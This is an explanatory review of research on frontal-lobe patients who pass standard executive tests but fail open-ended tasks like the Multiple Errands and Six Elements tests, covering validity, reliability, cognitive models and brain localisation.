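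Few good cases have been published, and it is hard to tell why. The disorder may be rare, or many people may have it but go undiagnosed because they score normally on standard tests and clinicians don't think to watch them do an open-ended task such as shopping.

Researchers can avoid this by recruiting patients before knowing how they will perform. Volle and colleagues did so in three London hospitals for their study of delayed intentions. They accepted every patient who met their entry criteria, regardless of the injury's location or the pattern of difficulties, but the criteria excluded people whose poor memory, reading or vision would have interfered with the tasks. They tested 67 people and obtained full data, including brain scans, for 45. Of those, 25 had frontal damage, which reached the front-most part of the lobes in only eight.

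## Do these tests catch what ordinary tests miss?

Three patients are enough to show that a person can sort cards well and run errands badly, but they cannot show whether an errands test is useful to clinicians for patients in general. Researchers have to give both kinds of test to a group of patients and compare the scores with how well those patients manage at home.

### Resembling life and predicting it

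Psychologists use "ecological validity" for two separate properties of a test. The first is that the test resembles something people do outside the clinic, and the second is that people who do badly on the test also do badly outside. In *The case for the development and use of "ecologically valid" measures*, Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006) call these "representativeness" and "generalisability" and want new tests to have both. They offer the Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests as examples of how to achieve this by starting from everyday situations in which patients struggle, instead of from a mental process that a theory proposes.

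A test can resemble daily life without predicting how well someone manages it, or the reverse. Naming ink colours doesn't resemble anything people do at home, but it might still predict who forgets to pay the gas bill. A pretend hotel office looks like real work, but if the jobs were so easy that everyone did them perfectly, the scores would predict nothing. Anyone can judge resemblance by reading the instructions, but checking prediction requires an independent record of the person's daily life.

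Suchy, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Six elements test vs D-KEFS*, argue that neuropsychologists often confuse whether a test resembles daily life with whether it predicts daily functioning. Standard executive tests have repeatedly predicted how well people manage everyday activities such as shopping and handling money, yet researchers still criticise their ecological validity, apparently because the tests look nothing like daily life. Researchers routinely call the Modified Six Elements Test ecologically valid, but the evidence that it predicts daily functioning is mixed. Suchy and colleagues list about a dozen papers that found a link and seven that found none, with one paper on both lists.

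### Checking the scores against daily life

A relative or carer usually records a patient's daily life by filling in a questionnaire. Burgess and four colleagues used one in a 1998 study, *The ecological validity of tests of executive function*, and gave a range of tests to 92 patients with various neurological conditions. The carers' answers fell into five clusters. Three concerned control: trouble holding back a response, trouble forming and keeping to an intention, and a kind of muddled memory. The other two concerned emotion and personality. Test scores correlated with the three control clusters but not with the other two, so a patient like EVR could do well on every test and still have a serious problem that his wife would notice.

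The intention cluster comes closest to strategy application disorder. Knight, Alderman and Burgess used it in 2002 to check a simplified errands test for hospitals, which they gave to 20 people with brain injuries. Examiners watching the same patient agreed closely, with agreement on the different scores ranging from .81 to 1.00, where 1.00 is perfect. Internal consistency, which measures how far the parts of a test rise and fall together, was .77, a respectable figure for a test with tasks as varied as buying stamps and finding out opening hours.

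Errors on the errands correlated at .70 with carers' ratings of intention problems, compared with .47 for the best standard test. If those figures were replicated, the errands would account for about half of the variation in the ratings and the standard test for less than a quarter.

Twenty patients are too few to be confident of that. In a sample this size, a correlation of .70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .37 to .87, and one of .47 with anything from about .04 to .76. These ranges overlap so much that the errands test may have no advantage. Hansen, De Amicis and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive Contributors to Multiple Errands Test (MET) Performance*, also point out that Knight's team made many comparisons, which makes it more likely that a high correlation arose by chance. According to the abstract of the 2002 paper, excerpted by Monash Health, "one other test correlated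 almost as well" with the everyday difficulties. Since .47 is well below .70, presumably either that test was not counted as standard or the comparison used a different rating.

A year later, a larger study, *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* (Alderman, Burgess and colleagues, 2003), examined whether the errands would work for more typical patients as well as for the rare ones with high IQs and chaotic lives. The test distinguished neurological patients from 46 healthy people, even after the researchers adjusted for IQ. As in the 1991 cases, many patients in this group passed the traditional frontal tests but failed the errands. This combination was strongly associated with the disorganised behaviour that people around them had observed in everyday life.

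The patients also tended either to break rules or to leave tasks undone, and each kind of failure was associated with different symptoms at home. Other groups have since found similar links. According to Monash Health's summary, Cuberos-Urbano and colleagues reported in 2013 that errands scores predicted the severity of everyday executive problems, with different scores predicting different problems. Webb and Demeyere found in 2023 that stroke patients' scores on the Oxford tablet version were associated with their disability and their ability to look after themselves, and suggested that it might predict these better than other cognitive tests do.

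A carer's rating is an opinion, and a husband who has had to take over all the shopping may rate everything badly. Suchy and colleagues instead recorded how people did on small jobs at home, such as paying a utility bill, cancelling a doctor's appointment or filling in a rebate form. They recruited 100 people aged 60 or over who lived independently and had no diagnosed neurological disorder, and analysed 93 after excluding seven with missing data. Participants did the jobs six days a week for three weeks. They had to do each one within set hours, which changed from day to day, and report back by email, telephone or post. They also rated their own independence, did a timed set of everyday tasks in the laboratory, and took both the Modified Six Elements Test and a battery of standard tests that included versions of Trail Making, verbal fluency and the Stroop.

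The standard tests predicted daily functioning better than the Six Elements score, which added nothing once the researchers had allowed for the standard scores. This counts against the assumption that a lifelike test must predict daily life better than an artificial one. It is weaker evidence about frontal patients, because the participants were healthy and their Six Elements scores bunched towards one end of the scale, leaving little variation to use for prediction. The result also concerns the ten-minute desk test, not the errands.

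In the study, how well people did the jobs at home also had no detectable relation to how well they did everyday tasks in the laboratory, or to how independent they thought they were. Researchers who say that a test predicts real life therefore need to say which measure of real life they mean. Carers' ratings, which support the errands test, may not agree with a count of bills paid on time.

### The challenge from Iowa

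In 2007, Tranel and colleagues ran a stricter trial of both 1991 tests. They compared four groups: nine patients with damage to the underside and lower inner surface of both frontal lobes, which they call the ventromedial region, eight with prefrontal damage elsewhere, 17 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex, and 20 healthy people. The groups were similar in age and education, and every patient was at least three months past the injury. Most of the patients came from outside Iowa City, so the healthy volunteers also had to be unfamiliar with the area to keep them from having the advantage of knowing where the shops were.

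| Group | People | Six Elements: tasks attempted, out of six | Multiple Errands: total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 9 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Other prefrontal damage | 8 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Damage elsewhere in the brain | 17 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Healthy | 20 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The three patient groups did not differ on the standard tests. No group's average fell in the impaired range, which the study set at two standard deviations below normal, roughly the bottom 2% of healthy people. Some individual patients scored that low on one test or another, but as a group, the ventromedial patients sorted cards and joined up numbers and letters about as well as people whose prefrontal cortex was intact.

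The ventromedial patients did worse on the errands than the healthy volunteers, and they made significantly more errors than the patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. Task failures accounted for most of this difference. The ventromedial patients also attempted fewer errands and completed fewer of them properly. They differed less from the other prefrontal patients, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The other prefrontal patients also had some trouble, completing fewer errands without a mistake than healthy people did.

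The shopping trip therefore revealed a difference between groups of patients that the standard tests had missed, as Shallice and Burgess would have predicted. Tranel and colleagues still doubted that either test would help a clinician diagnose an individual.

A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics shows why. They imply that, within a group, people's totals had a standard deviation of about 2.4 errors. If a clinic applied the two-standard-deviation rule to the errands, its cut-off would be a little over eight errors. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 39% of ventromedial patients would exceed that, so the clinic would miss six in ten patients from the group that does worst on this test. Lowering the cut-off to 5.5, halfway between the patients' average and the healthy average, would catch about four in five of the patients but wrongly flag one in five healthy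 people.

No two groups differed significantly on the desk-based Six Elements Test, and the researchers concluded that it had not revealed any compelling failure. But the published figures imply a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations between the ventromedial patients and healthy people. Psychologists would normally call that large, so the result is better described as inconclusive.

Another objection was that real-world tests take more work to run than card sorting, which needs only a table and a pack of cards. The Iowa team had to explain the rules at the hospital, take each person to the mall on a campus bus and follow them around. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* (2015) adds that real-world testing can require the consent of local businesses and is hard to repeat in the same form elsewhere.

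Tranel and colleagues also argued that ordinary tests already capture some of what the new tests measure. Card sorting and Trail Making explained roughly 20 to 35% of the variation in certain scores on the new tests. Hansen and colleagues found a similar overlap in 27 people with strokes or head injuries who did a hospital version of the errands in Toronto, but it depended on the type of mistake. Individual executive tests explained between 15 and 42% of the variation in how many errands people left out. They explained little of the variation in rule breaks, and no test of any kind correlated significantly with errands that people attempted but got partly wrong.

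So if the errands test detects something new, it may do so mainly through rule breaks and botched errands. But those two scores could instead be mostly noise. The count of botched errands pools 46 possible mistakes, from going to the wrong place to writing down the wrong price, and there is no particular reason they would share a cause.

### What defenders of the tests can reply

One defence is that the errands may reveal more after head injuries and malignant tumours, which were more common in the studies by Burgess and his colleagues than in Iowa. If so, the test works best when the damage is widespread, and it may be a useful measure of how badly a brain injury has affected someone's life but a poor guide to whether the frontal lobes are the cause.

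Levine and colleagues' 1998 comparison of focal lesions, head injury and ageing is limited evidence on this, because only ten of the participants had focal frontal damage. In the study by Alderman and colleagues, the two best predictors of how healthy volunteers did on the errands were their age and how often they asked for help, and those who asked more did worse. Doing badly on the errands is therefore not by itself a sign of frontal damage, especially in someone aged 75.

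The Iowa team may also have underestimated the sensitivity of the errands test by giving every error the same weight. Alderman and colleagues found that patients made more errors than healthy people, and different kinds of errors, and that a scoring method that took this into account made the test markedly more sensitive. Nobody knows how much this method would have improved the Iowa figures, since scoring rules that fit one group of patients often work less well for the next.

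The best reply is that errands tests help clinicians decide what to do about a brain injury, which they usually know about before the test. Antoniak and colleagues describe the Multiple Errands Test as a way to observe and count the effects of poor executive function on behaviour, rather than a true measure of executive function. Clinicians who use it say that it helps them judge whether a person can live independently. Hansen and colleagues give the example of two patients who both break rules, one because he loses track of them and the other because he can't stop himself. They need different treatment, but a clinician could not tell them apart from a card-sorting score. Tranel and colleagues also allow for this use and support the general aim of building more lifelike tests.

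### How far can a clinician trust the score?

The scores have to be dependable for this purpose too. Rotenberg, Ruthralingam and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement Properties of the Multiple Errands Test*, reviewed 33 studies of real-world versions of the test. They found high-quality evidence that different examiners give the same trip the same score, and moderate-quality evidence that the test distinguishes groups of patients from healthy people. Support for other kinds of reliability and validity was limited, and they advised clinicians to use the test cautiously.

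Agreement between examiners is the easiest kind of reliability to achieve. Antoniak and colleagues report figures of .92 to .99 for their department-store version, although the raters agreed less well on how often people used strategies. Two raters watching the same shopper will both record a return to the same shop, but their agreement doesn't show that the shopper would do it again next week.

The Modified Six Elements Test has shown poor test-retest reliability. Suchy and colleagues cite studies in which the correlation between people's first and second attempts was only .43 to .48. The figure for their composite of standard tests was .90 in earlier research. Part of the problem may be that people learn from the first attempt, as they do on the Hotel Test. In theory, a reliability of .45 limits the test's correlation with even a perfect measure of everyday functioning to about .67. This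 may be one reason some studies find a link with everyday functioning and others do not.

For a patient in treatment, it matters more whether a change in score reflects a change in their condition. Lee, Randolph and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-Based Assessments of Functional Cognition in Adults, Part 2*, reviewed research up to July 2022 on 25 tests that involve everyday activities. They found moderate evidence that the hospital version of the Multiple Errands Test is reliable, but no study of any of the 25 tests that measured how much a score varies when the patient has stayed the same, or whether it changes when the patient has improved. If someone makes eight errors in March and five in June, a therapist can't tell from the published research whether that is recovery or ordinary fluctuation.

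The norms, meaning the scores of healthy people against which an examiner judges a patient, also come from small samples. Shallice and Burgess compared their three patients with nine healthy people on the errands. The Iowa team used 20 healthy people, and Alderman and colleagues used 46. A cut-off that only the worst 5% of healthy people fail would depend on one person in the Iowa sample and two or three in Alderman's. Antoniak and colleagues tried out their version on 14 healthy adults with an average age of 27, who would be a poor standard for a 70-year-old stroke patient.

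Researchers can't simply pool these groups, because each did different errands in a different place. Even two tests by the same team may not match. Clark and colleagues wrote two errands tests for one Toronto hospital that were meant to be interchangeable. According to Monash Health, the team reported in 2017 that both could distinguish patients from healthy people but did not assess executive deficits identically. The department-store and tablet versions may eventually solve this problem, because they give everyone the same test.

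### How often does a normal score mislead?

There seems to be no reliable figure for how often people who score normally on standard tests have serious problems in daily life. The closest evidence is Alderman and colleagues' finding that "many" of their patients passed the traditional tests but failed the errands. Even an exact percentage from that study would depend heavily on where the researchers set the pass marks.

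Suppose that 1,000 patients take a card-sorting test and an errands test, that the scores correlate at .5 (about what the Iowa team found), and that the lowest-scoring 100 on each test fail it. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 32 people would fail both. The other 68 who fail the errands test would pass card sorting, so card sorting alone would miss about two thirds of the people who fail the errands test. Another 68 would fail only card sorting. In practice, patients take several standard tests and have more chances to fail one, so fewer people would fail only the errands test.

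The results would look the same if the errands and the ordinary tests were two imperfect measures of a single ability. A patient who passed one and failed the other would still tend to have less of that ability than a patient who passed both, and relatives would still notice problems at home. The link with behaviour at home therefore shows that the failures Alderman and colleagues saw weren't just patients having a bad day, but it doesn't show that the errands measure a separate ability.

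Whichever explanation is right, normal scores on card sorting and Trail Making give a clinician little reason to doubt a wife who says her husband can no longer organise a day. We don't yet know what share of patients who pass the standard tests have this kind of difficulty. It could be one in 20 or one in three.

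## What goes wrong: memory, planning or carrying out an intention?

Suppose a patient comes back from the errands without the stamps. He may have forgotten that stamps were on the list. He may have planned a route that never passed a post office. Or he may have known all along that he needed stamps and walked past the post office anyway. The examiner would record one task failure in each case, although forgetting, bad planning and failing to act on an intention are different faults.

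Shallice and Burgess thought their 1991 patients were like the man who walks past the post office. Their explanation builds on a theory of everyday action that Shallice had worked out a decade earlier with the psychologist Donald Norman.

### Habits and the system that overrides them

Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, start from the fact that people do many things without thinking about them. Someone can write a letter while listening to music, or brush an insect off their arm without noticing. The theory, which reached more readers as a 1986 book chapter, is about how the right action happens at the right moment and what changes when a person starts to pay attention.

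Its basic unit is the schema, a stored pattern for a well-learned action such as braking a car. A schema can be dormant, activated (ready for use) or selected (in control of what the person does). A familiar action happens in four steps:

1. A broad schema readies its parts. When someone starts to drive, the driving schema activates the schemas for steering, braking, overtaking and so on.
2. The surroundings add activation. Each schema has trigger conditions, and the better the scene matches them, the more activation it gains. A red light adds a lot to braking.
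3. Active schemas compete. Those that need the same hand or the same mental process inhibit each other, which keeps the person from trying to do both at once. Norman and Shallice call this competition contention scheduling.
4. A schema takes control when its activation passes a threshold. It then stays in control until it reaches its goal, runs into an obstacle, or something actively switches it off, even if its activation has fallen in the meantime.

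None of these steps requires thought. They are enough on a familiar road, but not when an action is new or badly learned, a mistake would be dangerous, or the person has to plan or resist a habit. For these cases Norman and Shallice proposed a supervisory attentional system, or supervisory system for short. It monitors what the person is doing and raises or lowers the activation of schemas, but it can't select an action directly. A large enough increase can start an action that nothing in view has triggered, and a large enough decrease can hold back one that the surroundings strongly trigger. When the supervisory system stops intervening, the schema's activation returns to normal. Motivation also changes activation, but more slowly and in favour of long-term goals.

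In the Stroop test, for example, the word "red" triggers reading, so the supervisory system has to hold reading back and boost the naming of the ink colour. A person who had lost the whole system should therefore do badly on the Stroop, and probably on card sorting, where they have to drop a rule that has been working. But two of the three patients from 1991 did well on a variety of frontal tests, so their fault must have been narrower than the loss of the whole system.

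The routine half of the theory is better developed. In *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, Cooper and Shallice turned it into a computer model, partly to help explain why routine actions break down in some patients. The supervisory half is vaguer, because most of what needs explaining is how the supervisory system selects which schema to favor and when.

### An appointment that nothing signals

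In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Burgess argue for a narrower fault, in which the patients could form an intention but could not "reactivate" it after a delay when nothing in the situation directly signalled it.

In the model's terms, the supervisory system doesn't add activation when the person needs it. Suppose someone has to buy a loaf and be at a particular corner 15 minutes after starting, and that a schema takes control when its activation passes 10 (an invented number).

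| Schema | From the errand list | From what is in view or earshot | Supervisory push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the loaf, outside the baker's | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Go to the corner, healthy person | 4 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Go to the corner, patient | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Go to the corner, patient whom somebody reminds | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

Both people buy the loaf, mainly because seeing the baker's window prompts them to. The street looks the same after 14 minutes as it did after ten, so only the supervisory system can prompt anyone to get to the corner on time. The patient still has the intention and could describe it if asked, but it never becomes strong enough to interrupt what he is doing.

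The fourth step of the model also helps explain why the patients in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* spent too long on individual tasks. A schema already in control keeps running until it reaches its goal. A long set of sums can't be finished within the 15 minutes, so the person keeps working on it unless the supervisory system intervenes.

*Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* describes two people, G.P. and V.B., who come close to this pattern. Both had focal prefrontal damage after severe accidents, and both said their most disabling mental problem was failing to do things they had meant to do. In one experiment, they had to start certain actions when a set time was up. They kept the information they needed but failed to use it on time. Healthy people remembered to start the actions 3.62 times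 on average, while G.P. never did and V.B. did only once. But after a prompt from the examiner, G.P. carried out 15 actions correctly, compared with 15.3 for healthy people. V.B. recalled 13.5, with or without a prompt, compared with 14.4 for healthy people.

G.P. and V.B. also missed actions that they were supposed to start when a particular event occurred. This suggests a wider problem than the 1991 proposal describes, since an event is at least some kind of signal, though it may be a weak one. People can use a bell as a reminder only if they remember what it stands for, whereas seeing bread in a baker's window can remind them to buy bread without any such link.

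In *Resistance to the impact of interruptions during multitasking by healthy adults*, Law, Logie and colleagues compared switches between tasks that people chose to make with switches that were imposed on them. Seven patients with poor executive function and 14 controls of similar age had ten minutes for four tasks, such as looking up telephone numbers and copying a tower of toy bricks. Red items earned ten points and all others earned one. Twice, the examiner unexpectedly made people stop and spend a minute writing down the names of pictures.

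The patients multitasked poorly, but the interruptions did not make them any worse. This fits the delayed-intention account, because the examiner announced each interruption and the unfinished tower was still on the desk afterwards as a reminder of what they had been doing. The support is modest, because there were only seven patients and the same interruptions had not harmed the performance of 80 students in an earlier experiment either. The interruptions may simply be easy to cope with.

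The account also doesn't explain why the push fails to come. A patient might never check the time, might check it without connecting it to the appointment, or might think of the appointment and still not stop what he is doing. Counting how often people turn the clock round in the Hotel Test would help separate these possibilities.

### Six scores from one test

An overall score on the Six Elements test can't distinguish forgetting from bad planning. So in *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking*, Burgess and three colleagues (2000) measured each ability separately. They tested 60 people with well-defined brain lesions and 60 controls of similar age and IQ.

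Their Greenwich Test consists of three tasks: sorting beads, sorting out tangled lines on paper, and building with plastic Meccano. Time is limited, and people have to switch between the tasks themselves. Red items are worth extra points, so people score more if they collect those in each task and then move on. The researchers recorded six scores.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Learn | How well the person has learned the rules before starting |
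| Plan | How good a plan they make |
| Follow | How closely they keep to the plan |
| Score | How well they do on the test, with a penalty for breaking rules |
| Recount | How well they remember afterwards what they did |
| Remember | How well they still remember the rules afterwards |

The delayed-intention account predicts that some patients will learn the rules, make a sensible plan and still be able to repeat the rules at the end, but will depart from the plan and earn few points.

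Different scores fell after damage to different parts of the brain.

| Site of damage | What suffered |
|---|---|
| Left posterior cingulate and nearby fibres (forceps major) | Everything except planning |
| Around the left anterior cingulate | Remembering the rules after a delay |
| Inner surface and front of areas 8, 9 and especially 10 | Keeping to the rules and switching tasks |
| Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Planning |

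The damage that lowered the most scores was outside the frontal lobes, in the posterior cingulate and the forceps major. The cingulate is a long fold on the inner surface of each half of the brain, and its posterior part lies behind the frontal lobes. The forceps major is a band of fibres that joins the two halves near the back. People who can't learn or retain the rules will do badly on everything that depends on them, so a poor result on an open-ended test isn't enough to show that someone has trouble with intentions.

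Areas 8, 9 and 10 are numbered regions on a standard map of the brain, running forward to the tip of the frontal lobe. Results from patients with damage there support the 1991 proposal better than those from any other group in the study. These patients broke rules and failed to switch tasks, but the damage did not affect their planning. Patients with damage to the right dorsolateral region did plan badly, which appears to be a separate problem.

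The researchers then used structural equation modelling, which treats measured scores as signs of a few underlying abilities and estimates how strongly those abilities are related. Three abilities accounted for the results: memory for information such as the rules (retrospective memory), memory for delayed intentions (prospective memory), and planning. Prospective memory and planning both depended on retrospective memory. This makes sense because someone who doesn't know that red beads earn extra points can't plan to collect them or remember to do so later.

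The evidence for planning as a separate part of the model is thin. According to *Multitasking* (Logie, Trawley and Law, 2011), planning did not reliably contribute to the model, but Burgess's team kept it because right dorsolateral damage had a distinct effect. They also had only one planning score, so they had to treat it as a perfect measure of the ability. All six scores came from the same test, so the model lacked an outside check on whether its "prospective memory" is the ability people use to get to an appointment on time.

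### Does a better plan help?

Logie and his co-authors ran such a check with 165 healthy students. The students took the Edinburgh Virtual Errands Test, in which they had eight minutes to do eight errands, and separate tests of memory and planning. They first chose an order for the errands, then had to recite the whole list correctly before they could start. They did the errands without the list or their written plan.

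Students who kept to their plan scored higher than those who changed it, whether or not the plan was efficient. Changing the plan may have lowered scores, but poor performance may also have led to changes, since a student who forgets an errand and has to double back has changed the plan. We therefore can't conclude from this result that patients need determination more than good plans.

Planning during a task did help to predict the students' scores, as did retrospective memory and memory for places and layouts, each measured separately. Many healthy people plan as they go, and a single score for a plan made in advance would miss that skill. This may be one reason why planning contributed so little to the Greenwich model.

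The separate measure of prospective memory did not help to predict performance. This is evidence against the view that open-ended tests mainly measure memory for delayed intentions. It is weaker evidence against the 1991 proposal, which is about what brain damage disrupts, because healthy students may all remember their intentions well enough for an eight-minute test. Their scores would then have to differ for some other reason. However, when Logie and colleagues fitted their own model, they found that memory and planning were only weakly linked to each other but both strongly influenced how well people carried out their intentions.

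### Rule breakers and people who leave things undone

*Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* distinguishes patients who break rules from patients who leave tasks undone, which suggests that more than one thing can go wrong. The two patterns went with different symptoms at home, which chance on a shopping trip would not explain, although some patients would make mostly one kind of error even if errors were random.

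Alderman and colleagues concluded that memory dysfunction and trouble with initiation (getting started) are two common and independent sources of failure. A person who can't get started will leave errands undone, but memory dysfunction seems the more likely source of the rule breaks.

In Norman and Shallice's model, a single fault could produce both patterns. The supervisory system has to boost the trip to the corner, which nothing triggers, and hold back a return to the chemist's, which the sight of the shop strongly prompts. If the system fails to boost the trip, the patient misses the appointment. If it fails to hold back the return, he breaks the rule against visiting a shop twice. The Greenwich results are compatible with this, because rule breaks and failures to switch followed damage to the same areas.

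But a general weakness of the supervisory system should make both kinds of error more common in the same people, whereas Alderman's patients tended to show one kind or the other. A single system could explain this only if boosting and holding back can fail separately, which would mean there are two faults rather than one.

Part of the split might also reflect a simple difference in energy. A patient who hurries in and out of shops will finish many errands and have many chances to break rules, while one who stands on the pavement will finish few errands and break almost no rules, even if both have equally poor control over their actions. Dividing each patient's rule breaks by the number of shops they entered would test this. If the slower patients broke rules just as often per shop, we would have good evidence of an initiation problem and little reason to suppose that the rule breakers had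 a separate one.

### Rules that people know and still break

If memory dysfunction causes rule breaks, it can't always do so by erasing the person's memory of the rule. The idea that frontal patients can know what to do without acting on it is older than the 1991 tests. According to *Disorganized behavior on Link's cube test*, the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria held that a frontal patient may have a plan of action that no longer regulates what the patient does.

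A Brazilian study, *Planning and strategy application disorders in frontal lobe lesion patients* (Gouveia, Brucki and colleagues, 2007), found something similar when it compared people with left and right frontal lobe damage on an adapted Modified Six Elements Test. The left frontal patients did badly because they were more likely to break the rules, not because their strategy was poor. Gouveia and her colleagues describe this as a failure to follow a plan, which supports the view that the trouble lies in carrying out intentions. But the same patients also did badly on verbal fluency and Trail Making, so they don't fit the pattern of passing short tests and failing long ones.

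Rule breaks also occur on very short tests. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* (Cipolotti, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2020) compared 53 patients, 26 with left frontal damage and 27 with right frontal damage, with 24 healthy people. In one test, people had one minute per letter to say words beginning with F, A and S. They could not repeat words or use names, so saying "Samantha" for S broke a rule. The researchers call an error a rule break when the patient has clearly understood the rule.

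| Average errors over three letters | Left frontal | Right frontal | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule breaks | 2.28 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Repeated words | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The left frontal patients broke significantly more rules than either of the other groups, but the groups did not differ reliably in how often they repeated words. So the patients were not simply losing track of what they had already said. As a group, they scored normally on reasoning tests, and those who reasoned less well did not break noticeably more rules.

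In a different test, people had a minute at a time to draw as many designs as they could by joining dots with exactly four straight lines. Patients with right frontal damage broke the rules 1.88 times on average, compared with 0.30 for healthy people. Nearly all the patients' rule breaks came from using too many or too few lines. Patients with left frontal damage averaged 1.06, which was not reliably different from either group.

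The delayed-intention account does not explain these errors well, because people had just heard the rules, had only a minute to work, and did not have to start anything later. The broader supervisory model explains them better. In this model, the letter S brings "Samantha" to mind and the supervisory system fails to suppress the name. Cipolotti and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the patients have trouble monitoring their own responses or resolving conflict between them. They linked rule breaks to damage in the left anterior cingulate and in the fibres that join the two halves of the brain.

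That location fits only loosely with the Greenwich results, in which damage near the left anterior cingulate affected memory for the rules and damage further forward led people to break them. The tests may measure different things under the same name. During the errands, a person may break a rule because it didn't come to mind at the shop door, 15 minutes after they read it. In a one-minute test, forgetting seems less likely to be the cause.

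The fluency results also suggest one reason short tests could miss a problem that shows up on long ones. The left frontal patients broke a rule about once every 80 seconds, and healthy people about once every four minutes. In a single minute, many people in both groups would break no rules. If those rates held for 20 minutes, the averages would be about 15 and five errors, a difference that would be hard to overlook. Errands offer fewer chances for mistakes than listing words, so these rates would not carry over directly. Examiners also usually score fluency by counting correct words, so a patient who produces plenty of those can pass despite including several forbidden names.

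## Is it one deficit with one place in the brain?

If the patients' problem is carrying out intentions, damage to one part of the brain might be enough to cause it. The main candidate is the rostral prefrontal cortex, the front-most part of the frontal lobes (roughly area 10). In the Greenwich study, patients with damage there broke rules and failed to switch tasks. Burgess and his colleagues have since proposed a function for the region, and other groups have tested people who have lost part of it. But Smith and colleagues looked for a single location in 2022 and didn't find one. They also doubt that there is a single deficit.

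### A gate between the world and one's own thoughts

People can attend to something in front of them, such as a sum on a page, or to a thought that nothing in view has prompted, such as "I should be doing the pictures by now". In *Function and localization within rostral prefrontal cortex (area 10)* (2007), Burgess and his colleagues propose that area 10 helps direct attention to one or the other, which they call the gateway hypothesis. On this view, the inner (medial) part of area 10 helps people concentrate on what they see and hear, while the outer (lateral) part helps them keep their own thoughts in mind. *The Structural and Functional Organization of Cognition* describes the two parts as inhibiting each other, so that more of one kind of attention means less of the other.

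In the Six Elements test, a person needs outward attention to get the sums right, but now and then they also have to think about the time and the parts they haven't started, then go back to work. If damage to the lateral part left the gate stuck facing outward, the person would keep attending to the sums and wouldn't think of the other parts. Card sorting should cause less trouble, because the cards are on the table and the examiner comments on every move. The hypothesis therefore offers a reason for the missing push in the 1991 explanation.

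Most of the evidence comes from brain scans of healthy people. Burgess and his colleagues report that tasks designed to require the two kinds of attention activated area 10 in the pattern they predicted. Prospective memory tasks also activated the region, and they found the same split between its inner and outer parts when they pooled many earlier imaging studies.

*Prefrontal cortical activation associated with prospective memory* reports a later experiment on a real street. The medial part of the region became more active when people carried out delayed intentions, most clearly when the intention was social. The hypothesis links that part to attention to the outside world, so people may have been watching for the moment to act.

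Scans can show that a region is active during a task, but researchers have to test people with damage to that region to learn whether the task requires it.

### People with damage to area 10

*Damage to the Fronto-Polar Cortex Is Associated with Impaired Multitasking* (Dreher, Koechlin and colleagues, 2008) compared seven patients with damage that included area 10, five with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and seven healthy people. The area 10 patients had an average IQ of about 110.

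Everyone saw letters from the word "tablet", one every three seconds, in a mixture of capitals and lower case. There were three versions of the task:

- In the delay version, people ignored the lower-case letters and judged whether each capital came straight after the previous capital in TABLET.
- In the dual-task version, they judged every letter against the one before it. Whenever the case changed, they instead judged whether the new letter was a T.
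- In the multitasking version, they had to keep the last capital in mind while working on the lower-case letters, then go back to it.

In the multitasking version, the letters might be A, t, a, B. At "t" the case has changed and the letter is a T, so the answer is yes. At "a" the answer is also yes, because A follows T in the word. At "B" the person has to remember the capital A from three letters earlier to know that B follows it in the word.

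The area 10 patients made more errors than the healthy people but were not significantly slower. Among the six with damage on the left side, the share of left area 10 that was missing correlated at .94 with errors in the multitasking version, so ranking these patients by that share and by errors gives the same order except that two neighbours are swapped. The total size of the damage did not predict errors.

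The comparison between groups gave weaker support for a single place. If area 10 were needed for multitasking in particular, the patients should have fallen furthest behind in the multitasking version, and they didn't. They also did not clearly do worse than the five patients with other frontal damage. The correlation with errors in the dual-task version was .65, which was not significant, but six people are too few to reliably tell .65 from .94. Dreher and colleagues attributed the lack of a specific effect to the small groups and to damage that spread beyond area 10.

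The task also differs from the errands because the case of each letter signals which job to do, so people never have to decide for themselves when to switch. The result suggests that area 10 helps people keep a pending task in mind while they do another, but a patient could manage that and still never move on from the first set of sums.

*The role of Area 10 (BA10) in human multitasking* (Roca and colleagues, 2011) compares frontal patients whose damage included area 10, frontal patients whose damage spared it, and healthy people. Only the area 10 group did worse than the healthy people at multitasking, and they also had trouble working out what other people think and feel. The frontal patients with area 10 intact did badly on a short screening test of executive function, especially where they had to hold back a response or reason abstractly. This makes it less likely that the area 10 group's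 multitasking failures just reflected worse executive function overall.

The results differ on which side of the brain matters. In the 2011 study, multitasking was worse in people who had lost more of the right lateral part of area 10, whereas Dreher found a correlation with damage on the left. Dreher's task used letters, which may depend more on the left side, and only one of Dreher's patients had damage confined to the right. One study may be wrong about the side, or the two may have measured different abilities, in which case "multitasking" is too broad a name for what area 10 does.

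### What fluid intelligence explains

Another way to look for a distinct deficit is to remove the part of each failure that a more general loss can explain. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, often falls after frontal damage. It also affects performance on most mental tests, so a patient may do badly at card sorting because of this loss alone.

In 2010, Roca, Parr and colleagues gave 44 frontal patients and 33 healthy people the Cattell Culture Fair, a test of fluid intelligence that uses shape puzzles (*Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*). The patients averaged 91 and the healthy people 104. Almost everyone in both groups also did card sorting and verbal fluency tests, and the patients did worse on both.

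The researchers then adjusted the scores for fluid intelligence. In effect, they fitted a line showing how many card-sorting errors people usually make at each level of fluid intelligence, then checked whether patients made more errors than healthy people at the same level. The published figures imply about one extra error for every three points lost on the Culture Fair. The patients scored 13 points lower than the healthy people, so they should have made about 4.2 more errors. They made 4.9 more, and the remaining difference of less than one error could easily be chance.

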